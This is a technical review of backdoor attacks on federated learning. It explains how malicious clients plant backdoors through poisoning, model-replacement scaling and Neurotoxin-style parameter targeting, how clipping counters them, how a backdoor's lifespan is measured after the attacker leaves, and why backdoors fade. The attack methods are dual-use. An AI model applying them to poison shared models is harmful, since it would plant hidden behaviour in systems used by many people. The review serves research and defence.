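# How long backdoors last in federated learning after the attacker stops participating

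## Federated training and the attacker who leaves

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as the users of a phone keyboard or a group of hospitals. A central server holds the shared, or global, model. Each participating device or organisation (a client) trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. The server has no access to the data behind those changes, so a malicious client can train its copy to misbehave on certain inputs and pass this hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, on to every user of the model. Once the malicious client stops contributing, further training by the other clients usually weakens the backdoor. In published experiments, this has taken from about ten rounds of training to more than a thousand.

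### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google, together with its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters. Each selected client makes one or more passes over its own examples and adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error. It reports the result, the server combines the reports, and the next round starts from the new global model. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, write the combining rule in this form:

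$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,(w_k - w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of selected clients, and $w_k$ is client $k$'s model after local training. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and the selected clients hold $n_S$ in total. The difference $w_k - w_t$ is the client's update. A client with 200 examples gets twice the weight of one with 100. If all selected clients hold the same number of examples, the rule is a plain average.

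*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the system that Google ran on Android phones. The server typically selected a few hundred phones for each round, out of perhaps tens of thousands that had checked in. Training a next-word model with 1.4 million parameters for Gboard, Google's keyboard, took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, over five days and across 1.5 million users. The system could also run secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of many updates. This protects users' privacy but also hides a malicious update among the others.

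### Backdoors and triggers

Backdoors predate the attacks on federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits that worked normally unless a small "x" appeared in the corner of the image, which made it give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. They also trained a model on American street signs that reported a speed limit when it saw a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. The backdoor lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. The "x" and the sticky note are called triggers. Researchers usually measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

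Ordinary users can supply a backdoor's trigger themselves, without the attacker altering the input. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give the example of a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant whenever someone types "my favorite restaurant is". Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked mainly with backdoors of this sort, which they call semantic. In their image experiments, the backdoored model classified green cars or cars with racing stripes as birds.

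### Dilution, scaling and clipping

The obvious attack is for a malicious client to mix triggered, falsely labelled examples into its data, train as usual and submit the result, but averaging removes most of the effect. Suppose ten clients with equally many examples take part in a round, and one of the model's parameters stands at 0.50. Training on the poisoned data moves the attacker's copy to 1.50, the value at which the backdoor works. The other nine clients are benign, meaning that they follow the protocol on unpoisoned data. They return the parameter at about 0.50 because the model has nearly finished training. The average is 0.60, and with a hundred clients it would be 0.51. A real backdoor spreads over many parameters, but averaging shrinks the attacker's change to each one in the same way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this plain poisoning, the usual baseline attack in the field,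 from one client in one round, and it failed to install the backdoor.

Their remedy was to enlarge the update before sending it. If $X$ is the backdoored model that the attacker wants to see on the server, the client submits

$$\tilde{w} = w_t + \gamma\,(X - w_t)$$

with a factor $\gamma$ that cancels the averaging. In the example $\gamma$ is 10. The client reports 10.50 instead of 1.50, and the average of nine values of 0.50 and one of 10.50 is exactly 1.50. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. It needs benign updates that roughly cancel one another, so it works best on a model near convergence, and Wang and colleagues add that the attacker must know the number of clients, the amount of data and similar settings almost exactly. The factor in the original image experiment was 100, although only ten clients took part in each round, because that server divided the summed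 updates by the total number of clients, which was 100.

One malicious client in one round brought the backdoor to almost 100% success without changing accuracy on the main task. Attackers who took part repeatedly needed to control only 1% of the clients to match plain poisoning with 20%. A few months later, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) described a similar "boosting" of the malicious update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that models forget backdoors planted this way so quickly that the attacker has to be present in every round.

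A scaled update stands out by its size, and norm clipping exploits this. The server measures the length of each update $\Delta$ (its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 / M)}$$

Clipping shortens any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ without changing its direction, and leaves other updates unchanged. With $M = 2$, the attacker's change of 10 in the example becomes 2, and the parameter reaches 0.70 after averaging instead of 1.50.

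Sun and colleagues tested the clipping rule on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round and an attacker in every round. In most rounds, nine out of ten benign updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The loss may depend on the task. In the word-prediction experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, clipping and added noise strong enough to defeat the backdoor also seriously reduced accuracy on the main task.

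An attacker can still install a backdoor when the server clips updates, but has to participate in many rounds before leaving. Wang and colleagues found that infrequent participation slows the attack, but the backdoor still succeeds if training runs long enough. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) clipped updates in every experiment in *Neurotoxin*, and their baseline attack needed 40 rounds of participation to reach full success on every trigger.

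### Why the attacker does not stay

Random selection keeps any one phone out of nearly every round. Sun and colleagues regard ten million clients or more as realistic for mobile devices, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. If 1,000 are selected from ten million, a given phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking part in each round. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Gboard model, it would take part 0.3 times on average, so most phones would never take part.

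Controlling many phones probably helps an attacker only a little. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker who tampers directly with updates can control at most about 0.01% of the clients in a production system, and one who only poisons data about 0.1%. In a system of ten million phones, 0.01% is 1,000. A malicious client would then take part in roughly every tenth round if the server selects 1,000 clients at a time, and every hundredth if it selects 100.

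Both calculations assume that every phone is equally likely to be in a round, which real systems only approximate. Phones in Google's system trained only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a device's chance of inclusion becomes very small when far more devices are connected than a round needs. To give its keyboard models privacy guarantees, Google later chose an algorithm that does not depend on uniform sampling, as *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains.

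An attacker's presence is intermittent because the server selects only some devices for each round. The attacker is gone for good only when their control of the devices ends or the devices lose access to training. Control is difficult to maintain. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about 25 dollars, and the attacker must also break into it, evade antimalware and anti-abuse services, and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Their experiments concern attacks that lower accuracy in general, but a backdoor attacker faces the same demands. The server's operator can also cut off access. Google's system used Android's remote attestation, which checks that the device and app are genuine, and Zhang and colleagues mention retraining on trusted devices as a deliberate defence.

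None of this applies directly to a consortium of banks or hospitals. Such a consortium has at most about a hundred clients, and the server usually selects all of them in every round, so an attacker inside one organisation could in principle keep participating indefinitely. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

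### Training after the last malicious update

Federated training continues after the attacker leaves. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that federated models keep receiving updates throughout their deployment, long after they have converged. Much of the training also happens before users see the model, so a backdoor that fades before release never reaches them. Gboard's language models typically train for several thousand rounds before testing and release. Bonawitz and colleagues report that users see no predictions from a model in training, and that engineers compare the trained model with competing models in live tests before releasing it.

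Google has since changed the order of steps for some of its keyboard training. The system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) first collects uploads from phones, then trains on the server side, in secure hardware and on a schedule that suits the privacy algorithm. In such a design, a phone can still influence the model after its last contact with the server.

Researchers simulate the attacker's departure in several ways. The simplest is a single injection, in which one malicious client takes part in one round. Another method is an attack window, a span of rounds in which malicious clients may take part, after which training continues without them. *SPA* (2025), for instance, used a window from round 2,000 to round 2,100 and continued training to round 3,000. The attack's ASR stayed above 90% throughout those last 900 benign-only rounds. Attackers can also participate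 sporadically, either at fixed intervals or whenever random selection picks them. Sun and colleagues compared these two patterns and found similar results, with fixed intervals slightly more effective.

Whether an attack is continuous or sparse can make a large difference to how long the backdoor lasts. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect crimes in surveillance video across four simulated agencies, one of them malicious, with dark scenes as the trigger. Continuous attacks peaked higher than sparse ones, averaging 77.1% against 56.7% under FedAvg. Yet in one configuration the backdoor settled below 25% after 53 benign-only rounds when the attack was continuous, and only after 250 when it was sparse. The experiment is far from a phone network, since its four clients all take part in every round. But in both settings, the backdoor may disappear after many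 benign-only rounds or level off at a rate that is still useful to the attacker. Kaur and colleagues consider which of these happens to be poorly understood.

### How durability became a goal

Early experiments already showed backdoors fading. Bagdasaryan and colleagues plotted the success rate of their backdoors for five rounds before a single injection and 95 rounds after it. The rate jumped to almost 100% and then fell at different speeds for different backdoors. Cars in front of a striped wall made a more lasting trigger than green cars, and unusual phrases lasted longer than common ones, though even a fairly poor backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. The team compared the fading to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's loss of an earlier task while it trains on a later one, and lowered the attacker's learning rate to slow it. Backdoors injected late in training outlasted those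 injected early. Durability was a secondary aim, and the team counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for a single round, since a security hole is dangerous even if somebody patches it later.

For the next few years, researchers mainly disputed whether an attacker could insert a backdoor at all. Sun and colleagues let benign clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, and expected those clients to correct the model. Their attackers kept returning, however, so the results don't show what happens to a backdoor after the attackers leave. Wang and colleagues varied the share of such examples held by benign clients. The backdoor weakened as that share grew, and the team's explanation was that honest training "erases" it. The attack was still fairly strong when benign clients held half of the examples. The team therefore recommended edge-case backdoors,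 which target inputs that are rare in benign clients' data, such as photographs of one airline's planes labelled as trucks.

Zhang and colleagues made durability the explicit goal in 2022. They argued that an attacker controls a limited set of devices for a limited time while training continues, so a backdoor that needs constant renewal may be gone before the model is released. They scored attacks by lifespan, the number of benign-only rounds for which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above a threshold, and proposed Neurotoxin, which places the backdoor in parameters that benign clients seldom change much. On a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, the baseline attack's ASR fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The baseline's 11 rounds are not directly comparable with the 20 or more that Bagdasaryan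 and colleagues reported in 2018, because the earlier study replaced the whole model in one unclipped step and set no fixed threshold, while Zhang and colleagues built their backdoors up over dozens of clipped updates and used different trigger phrases.

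## How durability is measured

The full record of a backdoor's durability is the curve of the global model's attack success rate (ASR) in every round after the last malicious update. Researchers usually condense this curve into a single number, but they don't all use the same measure, and the choice of measure can change which of two backdoors looks more durable.

### Exposure and persistence

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews distributed backdoor attacks, in which several malicious clients jointly plant one backdoor. It defines exposure as the attack's success while poisoning continues, and persistence as the attack success rate (ASR) in the rounds that follow, when only benign clients participate.

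Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) only when the attack ends can make a less durable backdoor look stronger. In one experiment, four malicious clients out of 100 attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The four clients either took part in every round for 20 rounds or were subject to random selection by the server over 200 rounds. Both versions had the same expected number of malicious updates, 80. When the attack ended, the ASR averaged 92.0% with forced participation and 87.0% with random selection. After 100 benign-only rounds, it was 32.0% with forced participation and 53.2% with random selection.

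Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of distributed attacks. Twelve report no rounds with only benign clients, so their results cannot support a claim about persistence. Six of the other seven state how long they kept measuring, which ranged from 30 to 120 rounds. The team could not obtain the full text of eight further reports.

### The measures

Lifespan, the measure behind Neurotoxin's 67 rounds, depends on a threshold $\kappa$, normally 50%. Zhang and colleagues number the rounds from the first one without the attacker and give this formula:

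$$l = \max\{t \mid \alpha(\theta_t, \hat{D}) > \kappa\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $\hat{D}$ is a set of triggered test inputs, and $\alpha$ is the ASR on them. The formula gives the last round in which the ASR is above the threshold, but the sentence introducing it defines lifespan as the first round in which the ASR drops below the threshold. These definitions differ by one round if the ASR drops below the threshold and stays there, but they can differ widely if it rises above the threshold again.

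Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, a paper on another attack designed to last, keep the formula and remove the ambiguity. Their $\gamma$-lifespan is

$$L(\gamma) = \max\{t \mid f(\theta^t, D_{\text{test}}) > \gamma\} - t_0$$

where $f$ is again the ASR, $t$ counts all rounds of training and $t_0$ is the round in which poisoning ends. If poisoning ends in round 2,000 and the ASR is last above 50% in round 2,050, the 50%-lifespan is 50.

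In the surveillance study *STAIN-FL*, Kaur and colleagues measure what they call threshold-based durability, which is the number of benign-only rounds until the attack success rate falls below a threshold and stays there. They repeat the count for five thresholds between 50% and 20%. An appendix also counts all rounds above the threshold, consecutive or not.

A simpler measure is the ASR after a fixed number of benign-only rounds, $t$, which Lian and colleagues write as ASR-$t$. In their review, a distributed attack called FCBA had an ASR-120 of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. The measure needs no threshold, but if $t$ is small, it cannot distinguish a backdoor that fades after 200 rounds from one that lasts 1,000.

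*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) averages the ASR over time, once starting after the first malicious update and once starting after the last. Only the second average isolates persistence, because the first includes rounds in which the attacker is still sending updates. The paper's attack, Anticipate, simulates other clients' later updates while it trains the backdoor. In one test on CIFAR-10, 100 malicious updates arrived at random during the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. Across five runs, the second average was 73.75% for Anticipate and 47.55% for the baseline attack. These averages don't show the ASR at the end of training. In the run the paper plots, the baseline's ASR after the attack window was only about 25%.

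Kaur and colleagues also propose a volatility-based measure, which tracks how much the ASR fluctuates, regardless of its level. They take the standard deviation of the ASR over the latest ten rounds and record when it settles below 10, 5 or 3 percentage points. A backdoor that held steady at 90% would pass this test immediately. The measure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the ASR itself, because an early result can mean either that the backdoor has gone or that it is firmly in place.

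### A worked example

Suppose an experiment runs for 100 rounds after the attacker leaves. The ASR is 90% for the first 20 rounds, 40% for the next 10, 60% for the next 20 and 20% for the last 50. The measures score this curve as follows.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| First round below 50% | 21 |
| Last round above 50% | 50 |
| Round from which the ASR stays below 50% | 51 |
| Total number of rounds above 50% | 40 |
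| ASR after 25, 40 and 100 benign-only rounds | 40%, 60%, 20% |
| Average ASR after the last malicious update | 44% |
| Round from which the ten-round standard deviation stays below 10 points | 60 |

A second backdoor that stayed at 55% for 30 rounds and then vanished would do better than the first backdoor on the first row, with a score of 31, but worse on the next three. Real curves do dip and recover. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the ten-round standard deviation took between 279 and 512 rounds to settle below 5 points.

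Their results also show that two measures can differ widely on the same data. For sparse attacks under FedAvg, the ASR took 120 rounds on average to settle below 25%, but it was above 25% in 336 rounds. Taken literally, these figures contradict each other, since an ASR that stays below 25% from round 120 cannot be above it in 336 rounds. The threshold-based measure apparently works on windows of 20 rounds, so it may miss brief recoveries. The paper's abstract uses the larger figure, which counts all rounds above 25%, whether or not they were consecutive. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between attacks. The gap described earlier, 53 rounds for a continuous attack against 250 for a sparse one, becomes 290 against 382 in the cumulative count.

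### Where the count starts and ends

A lifespan also depends on where the count begins. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025) studies backdoors in pretrained image models that clients adapt together. It describes its 60%-lifespan as persistence after an attack, but the formula returns the number of the last round above 60% and subtracts nothing, which implies a count from the start of training.

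Their results do not settle whether lifespan is counted from the start or the end of the attack. In the main experiments, attackers could take part until round 200 of 1,500. One CIFAR-10 backdoor reached an attack success rate of 95% in round 30 and has a listed lifespan of 90 rounds, which fits only a count from the end, because the attackers were still active in round 90. Another backdoor, on a set of satellite images, has a lifespan of "more than 1,500" rounds. Only 1,300 rounds remained after the attack, so that figure must be counted from the start.

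Counting a backdoor's lifespan from the start of training, instead of from when the attacker stops, can distort comparisons. On the satellite images, the backdoors in two versions of the model have listed lifespans of 330 and 767 rounds, a ratio of 2.3. If those counts include the 200 rounds before the attacker stopped, the backdoors survived 130 and 567 benign-only rounds, a ratio of 4.4.

Some backdoors outlast the experiment. Statisticians call their measured lifespans censored, meaning that the true lifespan is at least as long as the observation but otherwise unknown. Zhang and colleagues could not score two of their ten tasks for this reason. In one of them, Neurotoxin's ASR did not fall below the threshold for thousands of rounds. Kaur and colleagues enter "NA" where the ASR never settled below a threshold. Leaving such cases out of an average lifespan would bias it downwards, because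 they are the longest-lived backdoors. Reporting a lower bound, such as "more than 1,500 rounds", keeps the information. An average ASR can always be computed, but it also depends on when the experiment stops. In the worked example, it is 68% after 50 rounds and 44% after 100.

The opposite problem arises when an attack fails to insert a backdoor at all. Dai and Li print a dash for Anticipate under two server defences for this reason. If a comparison leaves out such failures, an attack that rarely works but produces long-lasting backdoors when it does can look better than it is.

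Even among successful attacks, lifespan depends on how firmly the backdoor was established when the attacker left. Vuillod and colleagues compared attacks that ended with ASRs of 93.5% and 99.8%, and the second had a 60%-lifespan more than three times as long. Backdoors with ASRs near 100% can therefore have very different lifespans, and longer training on poisoned data may extend a backdoor's lifespan with the same attack method.

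### Thresholds and chance

The choice of threshold matters much more when the ASR levels off than when it falls steeply. Dai and Li mostly use 50% but switch to 40% when they compare two networks. One of their backdoors had almost the same lifespan at both thresholds, 1,106 rounds at 50% and 1,120 at 40%. In contrast, the ASR of one continuous attack by Kaur and colleagues settled below 40% after 22 rounds, below 30% after 26 and below 25% after 53, but had not settled below 20% when training ended. A variant of the attack took 81 rounds to settle below 25% and 421 to settle below 20%, so it is more durable than the first attack at a 25% threshold but less durable at 20%.

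A threshold should also be well above the ASR that a clean model would reach by chance or ordinary error. In tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, Zhang and colleagues reason that the ASR is unlikely to fall below 50% even after the backdoor has gone. They therefore raise the threshold to 75% for these tasks. Several of their tables give 60% instead, so it is unclear which threshold some of the results use.

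The best baseline is the ASR of a model trained the same way without an attacker. This baseline is especially important for triggers that occur naturally. Kaur and colleagues count the attack as successful whenever the model classifies a crime in a dark scene as normal, but any detector misses some crimes, and probably more of them in the dark. They do not report how often an unattacked model misses crimes, so an ASR that levels off near 20% could reflect a surviving backdoor, ordinary errors or both. Their test set is also small. It has 190 videos of anomalous events, and only the dark ones count, so a single video changes the ASR by at least half a percentage point.

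The choice of test inputs can also raise the ASR of a model with no backdoor. If the attacker wants every triggered image classified as a bird, a clean model's correct answers on pictures of birds count as successful attacks. With ten equally common classes, these alone would give a perfect classifier an ASR of 10%. Lian and colleagues avoid this by leaving images of the target class out of the test.

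### Clean accuracy and random seeds

A model that gives the attacker's chosen answer to every input has an ASR of 100%, but it is useless and its operator would soon notice. Lian and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report accuracy on clean inputs for every round in which they report the ASR. Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy at the start and end of the attack and, for most tasks, when the ASR reaches the threshold. On their Reddit model, next-word accuracy stayed between 16.3% and 16.7%.

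Clean accuracy also shows how far training had progressed. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Neurotoxin*, clean accuracy was 67.5% when the attack began, 62.3% when the attack ended and 78.1% by the time the backdoor's accuracy had fallen to the threshold, so the model was still learning its main task while the backdoor faded. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors injected late in training last longer than those injected early, so a lifespan measured on a partly trained model may not hold for one near convergence.

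Finally, the same attack can give different results when only the random seed changes. The seed determines random choices such as which clients take part. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Lian and colleagues found an average ASR of 36.0% at the end of the attack, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points over five seeds. The attack tended either to take hold or to fail, so the average does not represent a typical run. Reporting only the best run makes this problem worse. SATA, another distributed attack in their review, has a published ASR of 86.7% after 100 benign-only rounds, but that is the best of three runs.

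Lian and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on the same seeds and publishing the result for each seed. Five seeds are still few, because if two attacks were equally durable, the chance that one would outlast the other on all five is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, slightly above the conventional 0.05 limit for statistical significance.

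## Theoretical accounts of why backdoors fade

Dai and Li wrote in 2023 that the reason backdoors fade was "still not fully understood", and the theories published since then each cover only part of the problem. They disagree about whether benign clients overwrite the attacker's weights by chance, their training directly counteracts the backdoor, or the whole model drifts away from the point where the attacker left it.

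### Overwriting a single weight

Zhang and colleagues explain fading with a toy case in which the attacker's model differs from the global model in one weight. The attacker sets this weight to a positive value, and any benign client may push it back down after the attacker leaves. If the benign clients' best model uses the weight, each round has some chance of erasing the backdoor.

They give no formula. The simplest one assumes that the chance of erasure, $p$, is the same in every round and that rounds are independent. The probability that the backdoor survives $t$ benign-only rounds is then

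$$P(\text{survival}) = (1-p)^t$$

Two invented values of $p$ illustrate the formula. If $p = 0.05$, the probability of survival drops below one half after 14 rounds and is 0.6% after 100. If $p = 0.01$, it drops below one half after 69 rounds and is 37% after 100. Under this formula, a backdoor should therefore last longer in weights that benign clients seldom change, which is the idea behind Neurotoxin.

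A real backdoor depends on many weights, and its predicted lifetime varies greatly with how many of them must remain intact for it to work. Suppose there are ten weights, each with an independent 1% chance of being erased per round. If the backdoor needs all ten, its survival probability falls below one half after 7 rounds. If any one of them is enough, this takes about 270 rounds.

The formula also implies that a backdoor that has survived 50 rounds is as likely to survive the next round as a new one is. This fits the baseline attack on the Reddit model poorly. That backdoor had a half-life of 11 rounds, so a constant rate of loss would have left the ASR at about 22% in round 24. The ASR had reached zero by then, apparently because the damage accumulated.

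Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, replace the constant risk with a countdown. In their setting, trainers update a shared model one at a time, without averaging. A backdoor stays above a chosen ASR for $\pi$ consecutive honest steps and drops below it on the next, but a single malicious step resets the count. If each step has a probability $m$ of going to a malicious trainer, and $h = 1 - m$, the expected number of steps until the backdoor fails is

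$$\mu = \frac{1-h^{\pi+1}}{m\,h^{\pi+1}}$$

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the team estimated $\pi$ at 27 with a threshold of 50%. With these values, the formula gives 181 steps if 10% of the steps are malicious, 33 if 1% are, and exactly 28 once the attacker has left. The theory describes well how an occasional attacker can maintain a backdoor. It cannot explain why the backdoor fades, because the team measured $\pi$ in experiments and used it as an input to the model.

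### Conflicting gradients

Benign training can also wear down a backdoor systematically. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which measures the model's error on triggered inputs when the attacker's labels count as correct. Its gradient $g_b$ lists how steeply this loss rises with each parameter. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the benign clients' loss on their own data. A benign training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the model from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_c$, and if the step is small,

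$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

The inner product $g_b \cdot g_c$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If $g_b = (1, -2)$, $g_c = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the inner product is $-1$ and the backdoor loss rises by 0.1. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and benign training strengthens the backdoor.

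Since $g_c$ is an average over the benign clients' examples, each example contributes its own positive or negative share. Dai and Li expect the main conflict to come from "interferers", benign images that carry the poisoned images' original label. If the attacker labels green cars as dogs, the interferers are images of ordinary cars, which look much like the poisoned images but train the model towards the label "car". Images of real dogs, which Dai and Li call "facilitators", should slow the forgetting because they carry the attacker's target label.

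*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) models the opposing effects of malicious and benign updates while the attacker is still participating. A fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious and trains with a learning rate $\beta$ times the benign one. If the two groups' gradients have equal length and point in exactly opposite directions, the malicious updates outweigh the benign ones when $\alpha\beta > 1 - \alpha$. With 10% malicious clients, $\beta$ has to exceed 9. After the attacker leaves, only the benign term remains.

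Gradient conflict does not easily explain how fading begins. If the attacker has trained thoroughly, the backdoor loss is close to a minimum, where its gradient $g_b$ is close to zero. The inner product of $g_b$ and $g_c$ is then also small, however strongly the two tasks conflict. For example, if $g_b$ has length 0.01, $g_c$ has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a benign step can raise the backdoor loss by at most about 0.001.

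In practice $g_b$ may not be that small. Averaging and clipping can leave the global model short of the attacker's minimum. Many attackers also train on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, minimising $L_c + \lambda L_b$, where $L_c$ is the loss on clean data. This training converges where $g_c = -\lambda g_b$. If these gradients are nonzero, they point in exactly opposite directions, and the first benign step raises the backdoor loss by $\eta \lVert g_c \rVert^2 / \lambda$. A model avoids this only if it fits both kinds of data almost perfectly.

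### Curvature and drift

Once the gradient is close to zero, the curvature of the loss determines how much a small movement of the model harms the backdoor. A matrix called the Hessian, $H$, describes the curvature by listing how each slope changes with each parameter. Suppose that benign training shifts every parameter by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The expected rise in the backdoor loss is then approximately

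$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_b] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameters. A backdoor in a wide, flat basin of the loss survives drift that would destroy one in a narrow valley.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian of the backdoor loss just after the attack ended. On CIFAR-10, it was 2,331 for the baseline attack and 668 for Neurotoxin. Random drift with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter ($s^2 = 0.0001$) would raise the backdoor loss by 0.117 for the baseline and 0.033 for Neurotoxin.

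The approximation also predicts how long a backdoor lasts. If each round adds the same amount of independent drift, $s^2$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the time to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the trace. Neurotoxin's backdoor should then last 3.49 times as long as the baseline's. In measurements, Neurotoxin's lasted 405 rounds and the baseline's lasted 116, a ratio of 3.49.

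Such close agreement is probably luck, because the rule fails on the other task the team published these figures for. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labeled positive or negative, the traces were 0.097 and 0.027, a ratio of 3.6, but Neurotoxin's lifespan was only 1.5 times the baseline's (416 rounds against 278). The trace also doesn't predict how lifespans differ between tasks. It was about 24,000 times as large for the CIFAR-10 baseline as for the Sentiment140 baseline, while the lifespans differed by a factor of 2.4.

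There are good reasons to expect the approximation to fail. It treats benign training as random movement, but the CIFAR-10 model was still improving at its main task, so its parameters were moving in a definite direction. The formula also gives every parameter the same variance, whereas Neurotoxin relies on benign updates being concentrated in a small share of the parameters. It ignores correlations between parameters, and it uses the curvature at the starting point, which is a poor guide to the effect of large steps.

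The direction of benign updates may matter a great deal. For the CIFAR-10 baseline, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in its steepest direction, was 899. That one direction accounted for 39% of the trace, in a network with millions of parameters. Benign updates along it would do far more damage than the average suggests, and updates that avoided it would do less.

Gradient conflict and curvature are parts of one process. As the model drifts by a small displacement $d$ from the backdoor's minimum, the backdoor gradient grows from zero to about $Hd$, which gives later benign steps something to conflict with. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that match images with text, bounds the effect of one clean fine-tuning step by combining the angle between the two gradients with a curvature term. A standard bound of this type is

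$$\Delta L_b \le -\eta \lVert g_b \rVert \lVert g_c \rVert \cos\varphi + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2 \lVert g_c \rVert^2$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle and $\kappa$ an upper limit on the curvature. *BadCLIP++* concludes that fine-tuning does not reduce the ASR if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough. In the bound above, "small enough" means at most $2\lVert g_b \rVert \cos\varphi / (\kappa \lVert g_c \rVert)$. This limit approaches zero as $g_b$ does, so for a thoroughly trained backdoor, the guarantee covers only very small steps.

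### A guarantee from clipping and noise

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, prove a result that resembles a theorem about fading. In each round $t$, their server clips the global model's parameters to a maximum length $\rho_t$ and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter. This differs from norm clipping, which limits each client's update. At the end of training, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and combines their predictions by vote.

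The proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which the attackers used clean data. It measures the gap between the two final models, with their noise, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero for identical probability distributions. If the attack took place in round $a$ and training ended in round $T$, then

$$D \le B \prod_{t=a+1}^{T} \left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right) - 1\right)$$

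$$B = \frac{2R}{\sigma_a^2} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \left(w_i\, \gamma_i\, \tau_i\, \eta_i\, r_i\, L_Z \lVert \delta_i \rVert\right)^2$$

The term $B$ bounds the gap immediately after an attack by $R$ clients. It grows with each attacker's weight in the average ($w_i$), scaling factor ($\gamma_i$), number of local steps ($\tau_i$), learning rate ($\eta_i$), share of poisoned examples ($r_i$) and trigger size ($\lVert \delta_i \rVert$). The constant $L_Z$ limits how strongly the gradient responds to a change in the data. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so every factor in the product is below 1, and each clean round shrinks the bound.

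After clipping, the clean and the poisoned model both lie within a ball of radius $\rho_t$, so they are at most $2\rho_t$ apart. Adding noise turns each into a distribution over possible models, and where the two distributions overlap, a model could have come from either run. This overlap shrinks the bound. With $\rho_t/\sigma_t = 1$, each round multiplies the bound by 0.68, so ten rounds reduce it to 2% of $B$. With a ratio of 3, the factor is 0.997, and 100 rounds leave 76%.

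If the divergence is small enough, the vote is guaranteed to come out the same for both models. When the winning class receives at least 70% of the votes and the runner-up at most 10%, a divergence of up to about 0.32 is small enough.

The theorem assumes that all the attackers act in the same single round, that the learning rate is small, and that the loss is smooth and convex, meaning it has no separate local minima. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but logistic regression does, and Xie and colleagues used it in their experiments. However, the proof needs convexity only for $B$. The shrinking factor follows from the clipping and noise alone, so it would be the same whatever the benign clients learned. It therefore describes how noise destroys information about the past, and has little to do with benign training correcting the model.

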